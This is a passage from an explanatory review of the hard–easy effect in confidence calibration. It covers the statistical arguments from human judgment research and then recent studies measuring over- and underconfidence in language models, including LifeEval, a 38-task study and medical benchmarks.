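| Random questions, own laboratory (17 sets) | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
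| The same, corrected for scale ends | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| The same, corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
| The same, corrected for both | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

With both corrections, the line predicts overconfidence of 3 points at 50% accuracy and underconfidence of 6 points at 100%. Plotting overconfidence against average confidence instead of accuracy also removed most of the effect, and neither the random nor the selected questions then had a slope reliably different from zero.

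Juslin and colleagues describe this as near elimination of the hard–easy effect, which slightly overstates the result. The last confidence interval, −0.47 to +0.07, includes zero but also a slope almost as steep as the uncorrected one for all random questions. Splitting the questions in half also introduces a bias, because chance variation in the half that measures difficulty flattens any slope, including a real one. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another.

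The correction for scale ends assumes that people's private confidence is perfectly calibrated and that they report it with random slips. Gigerenzer and colleagues' second experiment fits this assumption poorly. They gave 47 of their 97 subjects a scale from 0% to 100%, so that someone with a private confidence of 50% could slip below it. These subjects used the lower half for only about 1% of their answers, and their overconfidence was about the same as on the shorter scale. Perhaps they noticed that a number below 50% made no sense for an answer they had chosen, but that would mean the slips aren't simply random.

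### Why even a perfect judge shows the effect

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned the sceptical argument into algebra. Let $d$ be the share correct on a test and $f$ the average confidence. A hard–easy effect is a negative covariance between $d$ and overconfidence, $f - d$, across tests:

$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(d, f) - \operatorname{var}(d) = s_d\,(r\,s_f - s_d)$$

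Here $s_d$ and $s_f$ are the standard deviations of $d$ and $f$, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The covariance is negative whenever $r\,s_f < s_d$. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, this holds whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. A student who fills in confidence ratings at random has an $r$ of 0, and so always shows the effect.

A good judge shows it too. Merkle assumes that the judge has a chance $t$ of being right on each question, knows what that chance is, and reports it with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. Each test has $K$ questions, all from the same pool. Then

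$$\operatorname{var}(d) = \frac{1}{K}\big(E[t(1-t)] + \operatorname{var}(t)\big), \qquad \operatorname{var}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\big(\operatorname{var}(t) + \sigma^2\big)$$

(Merkle's published formulas also divide by the number of tests, a factor that cancels in the comparison.) Both variances contain $\operatorname{var}(t)$, because a test with harder questions lowers accuracy and confidence alike. Accuracy also varies through luck, since a judge with a 70% chance on a question is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. That luck contributes $E[t(1-t)]$. Confidence contains the reporting error instead, so it varies less than accuracy if

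$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1-t)]$$

If the questions' chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the right-hand side is 0.167. An error variance that large means a standard deviation of 41 points on a 50-point scale. With a more realistic spread, in which many answers are pure guesses or certainties, the right-hand side is 0.145. Estimates of $\sigma^2$ from real experiments range from 0.015 to 0.03, so the error variance would have to be about five times the highest estimate to violate the condition.

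Even error that large wouldn't remove the effect in this model. Reporting error is independent of luck, so the covariance is $-E[t(1-t)]/K$ whatever $\sigma^2$ is. Merkle also ran simulations that kept confidence within the limits of the scale, and the effect was missing from only 146 of 353,495 data sets. In all 146, the judge was close to certain about most questions.

Even a perfect judge, with $\sigma^2 = 0$, shows the hard–easy effect. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) simulated a person who knows the exact bias of each of many coins and predicts how they will land. The biases were spread evenly from 50% to 100%. On tests where 90% of the predictions came true, the person's average confidence was 77%. Where only 60% came true, it was 72.7%. A very high score usually means the coins were slightly easier than average and the person was lucky. The person can see that the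 coins are easier and raises their confidence a little, but they can't foresee the luck.

Merkle concludes that the hard–easy effect can't be used to distinguish good judges from bad ones. He adds that the published estimates of $\sigma^2$ probably include systematic bias as well as random error. This doesn't harm his own argument, but it weakens the correction that Juslin and colleagues made for scale ends, which may have removed some real miscalibration along with the noise.

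### Tests that really differ in difficulty

Merkle draws every test in his derivation from one pool of questions. Some tests are harder than others only by chance, and these differences shrink as tests get longer. With thousands of questions per test, all the scores would be nearly the same and a perfect judge's overconfidence would be close to zero on every test. Merkle calls the single pool a simplifying assumption, but his conclusion depends on it more than that term suggests.

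Suppose instead that tests can come from different pools. Let $C$ be the judge's average chance of success on the questions in a test, and $X$ the average confidence they would report without random error. The covariance then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(C,\, X-C) - \frac{E[t(1-t)]}{K}$$

The term with $K$ is luck, and it shrinks as tests get longer, unlike the term $\operatorname{cov}(C, X-C)$, which is population regression. The latter is zero for a perfect judge, whose $X$ always equals $C$, and negative for anyone whose confidence changes too little with difficulty.

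Suppose a judge always reports 75% confidence but has a 60% chance of being right on every question in one field and a 90% chance in another, so the reported confidence is off by 15 points in each. On a 20-question test in the harder field, the judge's score has a standard deviation of 11 points from chance alone, so it would be difficult to tell this judge from a perfectly calibrated one. On a 5,000-question test, the standard deviation is less than 1 point and the 15-point error is obvious.

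Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's number comparisons and Baranski and Petrusic's line comparisons both showed the hard–easy effect when difficulty was set in advance. In the number comparisons, the untrained subjects' slope was −0.63, almost three times what noise at the ends of the scale would produce. The groups were small, but the sceptical arguments don't easily explain their results.

Other experiments count against a general law. In 1988 Keren had people identify letters after a short or a long glimpse. They were right 64% of the time after the short glimpse and 77% after the long one, and overconfidence wasn't significantly different from zero in either condition. Ronis and Yates (1987) found the reverse of the hard–easy effect, with more overconfidence on general-knowledge questions than on harder predictions of basketball games. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to selection, since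 nobody can pick out trick questions about games that haven't been played yet. Merkle replies that two tests are too few to establish or refute a trend.

People can be miscalibrated even on randomly selected questions. Dorst asked 200 Americans to compare random pairs from the 20 largest US cities, and they were 80% confident and 68% right. He then grouped the questions by how many people had answered them correctly. People were 75% confident and 45% right on the hard questions, and 85% confident and 92% right on the easy ones. Grouping questions after the fact exaggerates the effect, so Dorst compared people with a simulated perfect judge whose scores matched theirs. People were still less calibrated than the simulated judge, but by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

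*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarizes Griffin and Tversky's psychological explanation for these errors. People pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, and too little to its weight, such as how credible the writer is. They are therefore overconfident when evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is plentiful but points only mildly one way.

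Some of the experiments behind this explanation used problems with a calculable answer. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and an observer initially has no reason to think that side is heads rather than tails. Three heads in three tosses make it 77% likely that the coin favors heads. Ten heads in 17 tosses give the same probability, because only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Tversky reports that people overestimate the probability when a small sample is extreme and underestimate it when a large sample is moderate.

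Lucky scores can't produce that pattern, and 77% is well away from the ends of the scale. Juslin and colleagues say that their corrected data refute the theory of strength and weight. The data do remove some of the theory's support from general-knowledge tests, but they don't affect problems like the coin problem. But the two coin judgments are equally difficult, each with a 23% chance of being wrong, so the bias would produce a hard–easy effect only if harder questions tended to come with more striking but thinner evidence.

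### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of the hard–easy effect has to measure difficulty independently of the answers it uses to measure overconfidence. Ideally, it would use questions with known probabilities, such as the age-at-death questions in Michael and colleagues' LifeEval benchmark. Otherwise, it needs a large number of questions, split into one set for measuring difficulty and another for measuring overconfidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated coding agent has a 75% chance of success on every patch, and a team checks 20 patches in each of ten programming languages. Luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 30 percentage points between the languages with the highest and lowest measured overconfidence.

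Difficulty should also vary while everything else stays the same. Keren's letter experiment did this by changing only how long people saw the letters. In a comparison of trivia with basketball, the subject, the source of the questions and people's experience all change too.

Noise at the ends of the scale looks like bias, so researchers need to examine the ends separately. They can check whether the hard–easy effect also appears in the middle of the scale, or simulate a calibrated judge with realistic reporting error and measure how far real answers differ from the simulated ones. Dorst's comparison with a perfect judge is a version of the second method, and it doesn't require a theory of how people form their confidence.

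Someone using a confidence gate has less reason to care whether the remaining effect reflects a bias in thinking. People act on beliefs they hold with high confidence, as Tversky points out, and a gate makes this a formal rule. When a gate accepts the rain forecaster's reports of 90%, rain follows only 78% of the time. Her errors are random and she has no general tendency to exaggerate, but the gate lets through only her high reports, some of which are high by mistake.

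## Whether language models show the hard–easy effect

Language models avoid some of the problems that made human experiments hard to interpret. They can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, which reduces the effect of chance on the results, and researchers can set most of them to give much the same output for the same prompt. A new problem is that a model may have seen the questions and answers in training.

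Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, each model reasoned briefly, chose an option and gave every option a probability. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. Over the whole study, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Weighting the six sets equally narrows the gap, with the published averages coming to about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy.

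| Question set | Task | Questions kept | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension, four options | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | Trivia, true or false | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic problems, five options | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
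| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others. HaluEval doesn't belong in this comparison, though. Its "accuracy" is just the share of supplied answers that were true, which is the same for every model and has nothing to do with difficulty. (Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers 96% confidence on average, although almost half were false.)

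The four ordinary sets are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. SciQ and SAT-EN are almost equally easy, but underconfidence was more than twice as large on SAT-EN. Noise in reported confidence can also produce underconfidence on easy sets, because reports can't go above 100%. Noise as large as Juslin and colleagues estimated for people would produce about 4 of the 5 points of underconfidence on SciQ, but only about 3 of the 12 on SAT-EN.

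No model scored near the 59% average on LSAT-AR. Four models got at least 95% of the problems right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The weaker seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence, while the stronger four averaged 96% and 94%. All 11 models saw the same problems, which were hard for seven and easy for four, so trick questions can't explain why only the weaker group was badly overconfident. The researchers kept only the 86 of 230 problems that every model gave a usable answer to. With 86 problems, chance would typically move a model's score by about 5 points, far less than the 41-point gap between the weaker models' average confidence and accuracy.

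### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

LifeEval changes the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex, the age they have already reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
2. The model guesses the age at which the person will die.
3. It states the probability that its guess is within the margin.
4. The researchers calculate the real probability from US life tables and subtract it from the stated one.

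A life table lists $q_i$, the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, a guess of $g$ with a margin of $r$ years is right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1-q_j)$$

where ages below $a$ count as zero. The product is the chance of surviving to age $i$. Suppose a woman has reached 98, the margin is one year and the model guesses 99. With made-up death rates of 30% at 98, 30% at 99 and 35% at 100, the guess is right with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.35, or about 68%. A model that states 80% is therefore 12 points overconfident.

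The score is a probability, not a hit or a miss, so luck can't affect it. Merkle's finding that even a perfect judge shows the hard–easy effect doesn't apply here, because a perfect judge would state the life-table probability every time and have no overconfidence on any question.

The models showed the effect. With a one-year margin, they averaged 34.2% confidence when the real probability averaged 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they averaged 80.5% confidence when the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points as the real probability rose by 82, a sensitivity of 0.56. Noise at the ends of the scale explains only a minor part of this mismatch. If the noise were as large as it is in people, it would turn a true 9.6% into about 12% and a true 92% into just under 90%.

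### Reasoning models and chat models

The models differ greatly, which the averages don't show. For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated a coefficient for how much overconfidence rises as the best possible guess becomes less likely to be right. A coefficient of 0 means confidence follows difficulty perfectly, and 1 means it doesn't respond to difficulty at all. The coefficient is therefore roughly 1 minus sensitivity.

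The mean was 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 0.732 for the six chat models, which normally reply more directly. Most of the chat models chose sensible ages but misjudged how likely those ages were to be right. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and every model except the smallest scored between 53% and 55%, so poor guesses don't explain the difference.

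| Model | Type | LifeEval coefficient | Answers with strong signs of a memorized life table | LSAT-AR accuracy | LSAT-AR confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.05 | 72% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.09 | 71% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.18 | 0% | 42% | 81% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.19 | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.19 | 35% | 97% | 97% |
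| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0% | 45% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.60 | 0% | 36% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.78 | 1% | 35% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.87 | 7% | 38% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.94 | 10% | 34% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 1.00 | 0% | 29% | 67% |

Memorization could explain part of the split. The life tables are public, and a model that remembers them can use them to set the right confidence. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in all 8,261 LifeEval answers for signs of specific table values, and it found strong signs in 22%, mostly from models with low coefficients. The check could have missed some cases, because a model can use a remembered figure without mentioning it.

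The two Claude Sonnet models are the best evidence that memorization doesn't fully explain low coefficients, because theirs were low despite almost no strong signs of memorization. When the researchers kept only answers with no sign of memorization, the coefficient was 0.177 for Sonnet 3.7 on 692 questions and 0.990 for Haiku 3 on 731. The same filter raised o3's coefficient from 0.189 to 0.412, but left only 36 questions. Sonnet and Haiku differ in more than reasoning, so comparing them doesn't show that reasoning accounts for the lower coefficient. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model, also had a coefficient like those of the reasoning models.

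A low coefficient on LifeEval doesn't carry over to other questions. From SciQ to LSAT-AR, Sonnet 3.7's accuracy dropped by 55 points but its confidence dropped by only 12. That is a sensitivity of 0.21, compared with about 0.82 on LifeEval. GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.10 from SciQ to LSAT-AR and 0.40 on LifeEval. This is probably because LifeEval states the difficulty in the prompt, where one year is obviously a narrower margin than 20. On a logic problem, the model has to detect that its own reasoning has failed. LifeEval is therefore a clean test of whether models adjust to difficulty stated in the prompt, but it probably overestimates how well they adjust when they have to detect the difficulty themselves.

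Some of the chat models' errors may come from reporting round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidence reports were multiples of 5, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Stated confidence correlated with the real probability at 0.94 among reasoning models and 0.48 among chat models.

### Confidence and effort on 38 tasks

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of questions in *Beyond Confidence*. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight fields, including coding, math, science and reading other people's emotions. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the hard ones came from benchmarks that still challenge leading models, such as Humanity's Last Exam. Each field had about 400 questions at each difficulty level, enough to make chance a minor concern.

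After each answer, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated six other things, including its ability to solve the task and the effort it had put in. To compare ratings with accuracy, the researchers rescaled each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. For example, if a model's confidence ratings ran from 4 to 10, a 7 became 0.5. They reversed the effort scale so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

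This conversion makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret, because a confidence rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean a 50% or 70% chance of being right. The change in ratings between standard and hard tasks is more meaningful. If both sets of tasks share the same scale, stretching it makes a drop in ratings look larger, which should hide some of the hard–easy effect.

The table shows the converted rating minus accuracy, in percentage points.

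| Model | Confidence, standard | Confidence, hard | Effort, standard | Effort, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | +10.8 | +37.2 | +1.5 | +25.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2.5 | +19.6 | −16.9 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 | +33.1 | +3.0 | +15.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10.2 | +34.0 | +1.8 | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25.2 | +49.2 | −11.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | +16.5 | +33.6 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
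| Qwen 3 30B, instruct | +16.8 | +56.6 | −19.3 | −5.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +17.4 | +42.0 | +0.7 | +21.5 |
| Phi 4 14B | +35.6 | +52.1 | +8.2 | +21.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | +22.3 | +34.7 | +14.7 | +27.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B, instruct | +40.8 | +62.9 | +4.7 | +17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +37.0 | +53.4 | +5.4 | +8.6 |

The confidence gap was larger on hard tasks for every model, and the average gap rose from 20 to 42 points. There was almost no underconfidence on easy tasks, apart from a small amount in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The Qwen models give a better comparison of reasoning and chat models than LifeEval does, because each pair shares a family and size. From standard to hard tasks, the gap grew by 17 points for the 30B reasoning model and by 40 for the 30B instruct model, which answers without extended reasoning. For the 4B models, it grew by 12 and 22 points, respectively. The instruct models' accuracy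 may also have dropped more than the reasoning models' did, which would widen their gap even if their confidence responded to difficulty equally well.

Two of the researchers' choices probably inflate the result. They selected the hard tasks because models struggle with them, which raises the problem of trick questions again. They also graded Humanity's Last Exam by exact text match, so a correct answer in a different notation counted as wrong. Neither choice seems likely to account for 22 points across 12 models and many different tasks, but the true effect may be smaller.

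Effort ratings were closer to accuracy than confidence ratings were. Their average gap was about zero on standard tasks and 13 points on hard ones, so they also show the hard–easy effect, but in a milder form. Effort was also most often the best rating for separating right answers from wrong ones. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average, though this gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. Within individual fields, confidence was still most often the best rating for the GPT and Claude models. Effort did best on tasks that required reasoning. Confidence and ability did better on factual recall, presumably because a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one.

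*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why effort might work. The researchers defined a math problem's difficulty for each model as the share of other models that got it wrong. Harder problems tended to have longer solutions, with average correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 on two benchmarks, and answers that changed when the researchers reworded the problem. Both patterns held even among problems the model got right. A model's output therefore contains information about difficulty that its stated confidence may not reflect.

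Asking a model how hard a problem is may not produce an accurate answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each task. They recognized the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their own success.

Human difficulty labels aren't a good substitute either. Bao and colleagues found correlations of only 0.35 and 0.54 between human difficulty ratings and the share of models that failed. A study that sorts questions by how hard people find them will therefore group questions that are easy for a model with ones that are hard for it, which makes any hard–easy effect harder to detect.

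### Asking before the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. The models were overconfident on hard questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than that of the people in Moore and Healy's trivia experiment. Higher-level questions weren't always harder for the models. Claude 3 Sonnet got 49% of the high school physics questions right and 52% of the college ones.

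How the models compare with people depends on which human study is used. Moore and Healy's subjects had a sensitivity of 0.88 between the hard and easy quizzes, while Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained subjects had 0.37. Someone who knows almost none of the answers on an open-ended quiz will almost certainly notice, whereas multiple-choice questions always include a plausible answer to pick. Xu and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice questions, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two-choice test is arguably the closer match. Compared with the untrained subjects on that test, the models on LifeEval were more sensitive on average, while GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 were less sensitive between SciQ and LSAT-AR.

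Xu and colleagues also proposed a different way to ask. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. A separate prompt asks for the answers. The fairest baseline is a quiz prompt, in which the model answers the ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply. Compared with that, asking first lowered the average ECE from 17.9 to 13.2 points for GPT-4o, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 24.7 to 14.5 for Llama 3. (The published table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude.)

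Most of this improvement came from lower confidence in general. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more responsive to difficulty. The other two models also became less confident on easy questions, where their confidence had been about right. On college biology, Llama 3 was right about 90% of the time, and its ECE rose from 5.0 points with the quiz prompt to 17.1. Also, 100 questions in groups of ten yield only ten estimates.

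Changing how confidence is measured can turn a finding of severe overconfidence on hard questions into one of underconfidence. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models, GPT-4o's confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31% when it gave an answer and a confidence together. When it estimated its score beforehand, it predicted 25% and got 36%.

Confidence also depends on the role a prompt assigns. Xu and colleagues found that confidence rose when they told the models to answer as an expert and fell when they told them to answer as a layman, while accuracy stayed about the same.

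### Why large models can look worse on easy questions

Chhikara (2025) reports in *Mind the Confidence Gap* that large models can become worse calibrated on easier questions, which seems to contradict the hard–easy pattern. He tested nine models on SimpleQA, the medium-difficulty FaVIQ, and the easier TriviaQA. Each model answered the questions once in its own words and once by choosing from four options.

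| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | FaVIQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, own words | 35% | 56% | 90% |
| ECE, own words | 0.450 | 0.315 | 0.071 |
| Accuracy, four options | 73% | 81% | 96% |
| ECE, four options | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.083 |

All nine models had their highest ECE on SimpleQA and their lowest on TriviaQA when they answered in their own words, which fits the hard–easy effect. Adding answer options lowered ECE in nearly every case, but on TriviaQA it surprisingly raised ECE from 0.071 to 0.083 for GPT-4o and from 0.025 to 0.048 for GPT-4 Turbo. With options, GPT-4o was also worse calibrated on TriviaQA than on either harder set.

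Chhikara suggests that the options inflated confidence on questions that were already easy, but the arithmetic doesn't support this for GPT-4o. It got 95.55% of the questions right, so even if it had been certain of every answer, overconfidence could have added at most 0.045 to its ECE. The remaining 0.038 or more must be underconfidence, which supports the hard–easy effect. This is easy to miss because ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

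The worked examples in the prompts may have encouraged this. The examples for open-ended questions assigned 91% confidence to Paris being the capital of France and 81% to Irvine being in California. A model that imitates such numbers will be underconfident on questions it almost always gets right.

### When the measure sets the level of confidence

Confidence measures that give high numbers will suit easy questions, and those that give low numbers will suit hard ones. Kim and Kang saw this in token confidence, which was high when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer and low when measured after the question alone. The high scores were usually better calibrated in the ten combinations of model and question set with accuracy above 50%, but never in those with accuracy below 50%. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which measure is better, depending on whether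 they test only easy or only hard questions.

Stated and token confidence can also differ in how much they fall when a model is wrong. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high on average, but they varied more and exceeded 80% significantly more often for correct answers. Michael and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two measures for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. They warn that the token probabilities they measured are less meaningful, because each model had usually already named its answer in its reasoning.

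None of this makes the hard–easy effect an artefact of measurement, because LifeEval and the 38-task study used the same method for easy and hard questions. But the crossover point, the accuracy at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence, depends on both the model and the method, so a crossover measured with one prompt can't be used to correct confidence elicited with another.

### Comparisons with people on the same questions

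Comparing models with people is fairer when both answer the same questions. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports live trivia matches between 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. Each of the 243 questions was a series of clues that became easier, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer. A team that interrupted early and answered wrongly lost points, so playing well required good calibration.

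People were generally better calibrated than the models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often, especially early on, when the clues were still hard. This design holds the answer constant while difficulty changes, which few other studies do. But it put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked, and revised the clues until it kept guessing wrong almost to the end. Sung and colleagues encouraged clues that produced confident mistakes. Second, they set each model's confidence threshold for interrupting using older, non-adversarial questions, and a threshold that works on those will let through too many errors on questions designed to mislead.

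Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and models to estimate their performance before and after a task. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the two groups had similar success rates and both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterward. A person who expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterward.

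In Moore and Healy's model, the hard–easy effect is largest when someone relies entirely on their prior expectations and never revises an estimate. This would explain a flat line like Haiku 3's on LifeEval, although other explanations would also fit.

Language models aren't always more overconfident than people. In early results on predicting American football games, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) found that ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. For all three, confidence did little to distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

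### Newer models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested some of the more recent models in these experiments, GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, though better models have since replaced them. All three were less overconfident on standard tasks than most of the smaller models, but their overconfidence still grew by 22 to 26 points on hard tasks, close to the average increase for all 12 models. Greater ability had reduced their overconfidence without making it noticeably less dependent on difficulty.

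As models improve, a fixed set of questions becomes easier for them, and if they keep reporting confidence in the same way, their overconfidence can turn into underconfidence. For example, o3 was underconfident on four benchmarks. Its average confidence was 83% on BoolQ, 82% on LSAT-AR, 83% on SciQ and 76% on SAT-EN, while its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. The gap on SAT-EN was 22 points. A team that lowered o3's confidence scores to correct for an older model's overconfidence would make this error worse.

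LifeEval has an advantage for testing later models because no amount of ability can raise the best possible score above 56.8%. However, later models may have memorized the life tables even more thoroughly. Supplying invented tables in the prompt instead would solve that problem but turn the test into an arithmetic exercise.

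## Miscalibration that differs from one domain to another

Domain-dependent miscalibration is easier to act on than the hard–easy effect, because people can usually identify a task's domain before they know its difficulty. But it is easy to miss, because the usual measures pool tasks from all domains.

### An error that disappears in the average

Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every task. Half of its tasks are database queries, which it gets right 95% of the time, and half are tax questions, which it gets right 65% of the time.

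| | Database queries | Tax questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Overconfidence (points) | −15 | +15 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The pooled model is perfectly calibrated by the standard definition, since 80% of its 80% answers are correct. Yet the number is 15 points off for every task it will ever do. (GPT-5-mini makes offsetting errors of this kind across different decision tasks.)

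If every domain uses the same bins, the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is never larger than the weighted average of the domains' own ECEs, because overconfidence in one domain can cancel underconfidence in another within a bin. A model can therefore have a low pooled ECE and still be badly miscalibrated in individual domains.

The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either. This model scores 0.16, the same as it would if every task had an 80% chance of success. Reporting 95% on queries and 65% on tax questions would lower the score to about 0.14 and raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73, but finding that improvement requires splitting the results by domain.

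The zero overall gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the mix of tasks. If tax season brings four tax questions for every query, accuracy falls to 71% and the same model becomes 9 points overconfident overall. Multicalibration is stricter and requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups, which may overlap.

In this example the hard–easy effect explains everything, because the domains differ in accuracy and confidence doesn't respond. Domain matters in its own right only if the gaps differ between domains where the model is equally accurate. Suppose another model gets 75% of both contract and tax questions right, but reports 90% confidence on contracts and 60% on tax. It is 15 points overconfident in one domain and 15 points underconfident in the other, and no rule that relates overconfidence to accuracy alone could produce both. (Pooled ECE does catch this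 case, because the 90s and the 60s fall in different bins.)

One way to write the distinction is

$$g_D = h(a_D) + \delta_D$$

where $g_D$ is overconfidence in domain $D$, $a_D$ is accuracy there, $h(a_D)$ is the overconfidence the model typically shows at that accuracy, and $\delta_D$ is whatever the domain adds. Most studies of a single field measure only the total, $g_D$.

### Medical models and medical questions

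Results are mixed on whether extra medical training helps small models judge their own medical answers. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,179 closed-ended questions about medical images and had each model state its confidence. The table gives ECE in percentage points for the three collections the questions came from.

| Model | Training | Med-VQA | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | Mean |
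|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 47.7 | 39.4 | 45.7 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 25.9 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| Molmo | General | 25.1 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 27.7 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 20.8 | 25.6 | 30.5 | 25.6 |

Du and colleagues contrast LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that fine-tuning, or further training on specialist examples, may damage calibration. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest error of the four. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, so the training method may matter more than the field.

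The comparison is also limited because the published table omits accuracy, which ECE partly reflects, as Yang and colleagues showed. All the questions are medical, so the results can't show whether any of these models is worse calibrated in medicine than elsewhere. LLaVA-NeXT's calibration error varied by 11 points between collections of medical images, nearly as much as the gap between its mean and LLaVA-Med's. Mean AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 for all four models, so their confidence was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

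*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a medically fine-tuned version of it. When choosing the right definition of a term from a patient's record, the medical version got 74.1% right and the general version 76.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. When deciding whether a term in a record was medical jargon, the medical version scored 53.1% and the general version 58.8%, while random guessing would score 50%.

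On both tasks, the medical version was right less often than its higher confidence levels implied, while the general version stayed closer to calibration. The errors on the second task suggest that the medical training produced a strong lean toward one answer, which can raise confidence and lower accuracy at the same time. In 368 cases only the medical version was wrong, and in 367 of them it had labeled an ordinary term as jargon. It preferred its wrong answers by a margin equivalent to roughly 95% confidence, compared with 84% for the general version's errors.

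### When the right answer is missing

Larger models can also become badly miscalibrated in medicine when a question changes. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, first in their original form and then with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". In the altered version, only that option counted as correct.

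| Model | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Accuracy, altered | Confidence, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
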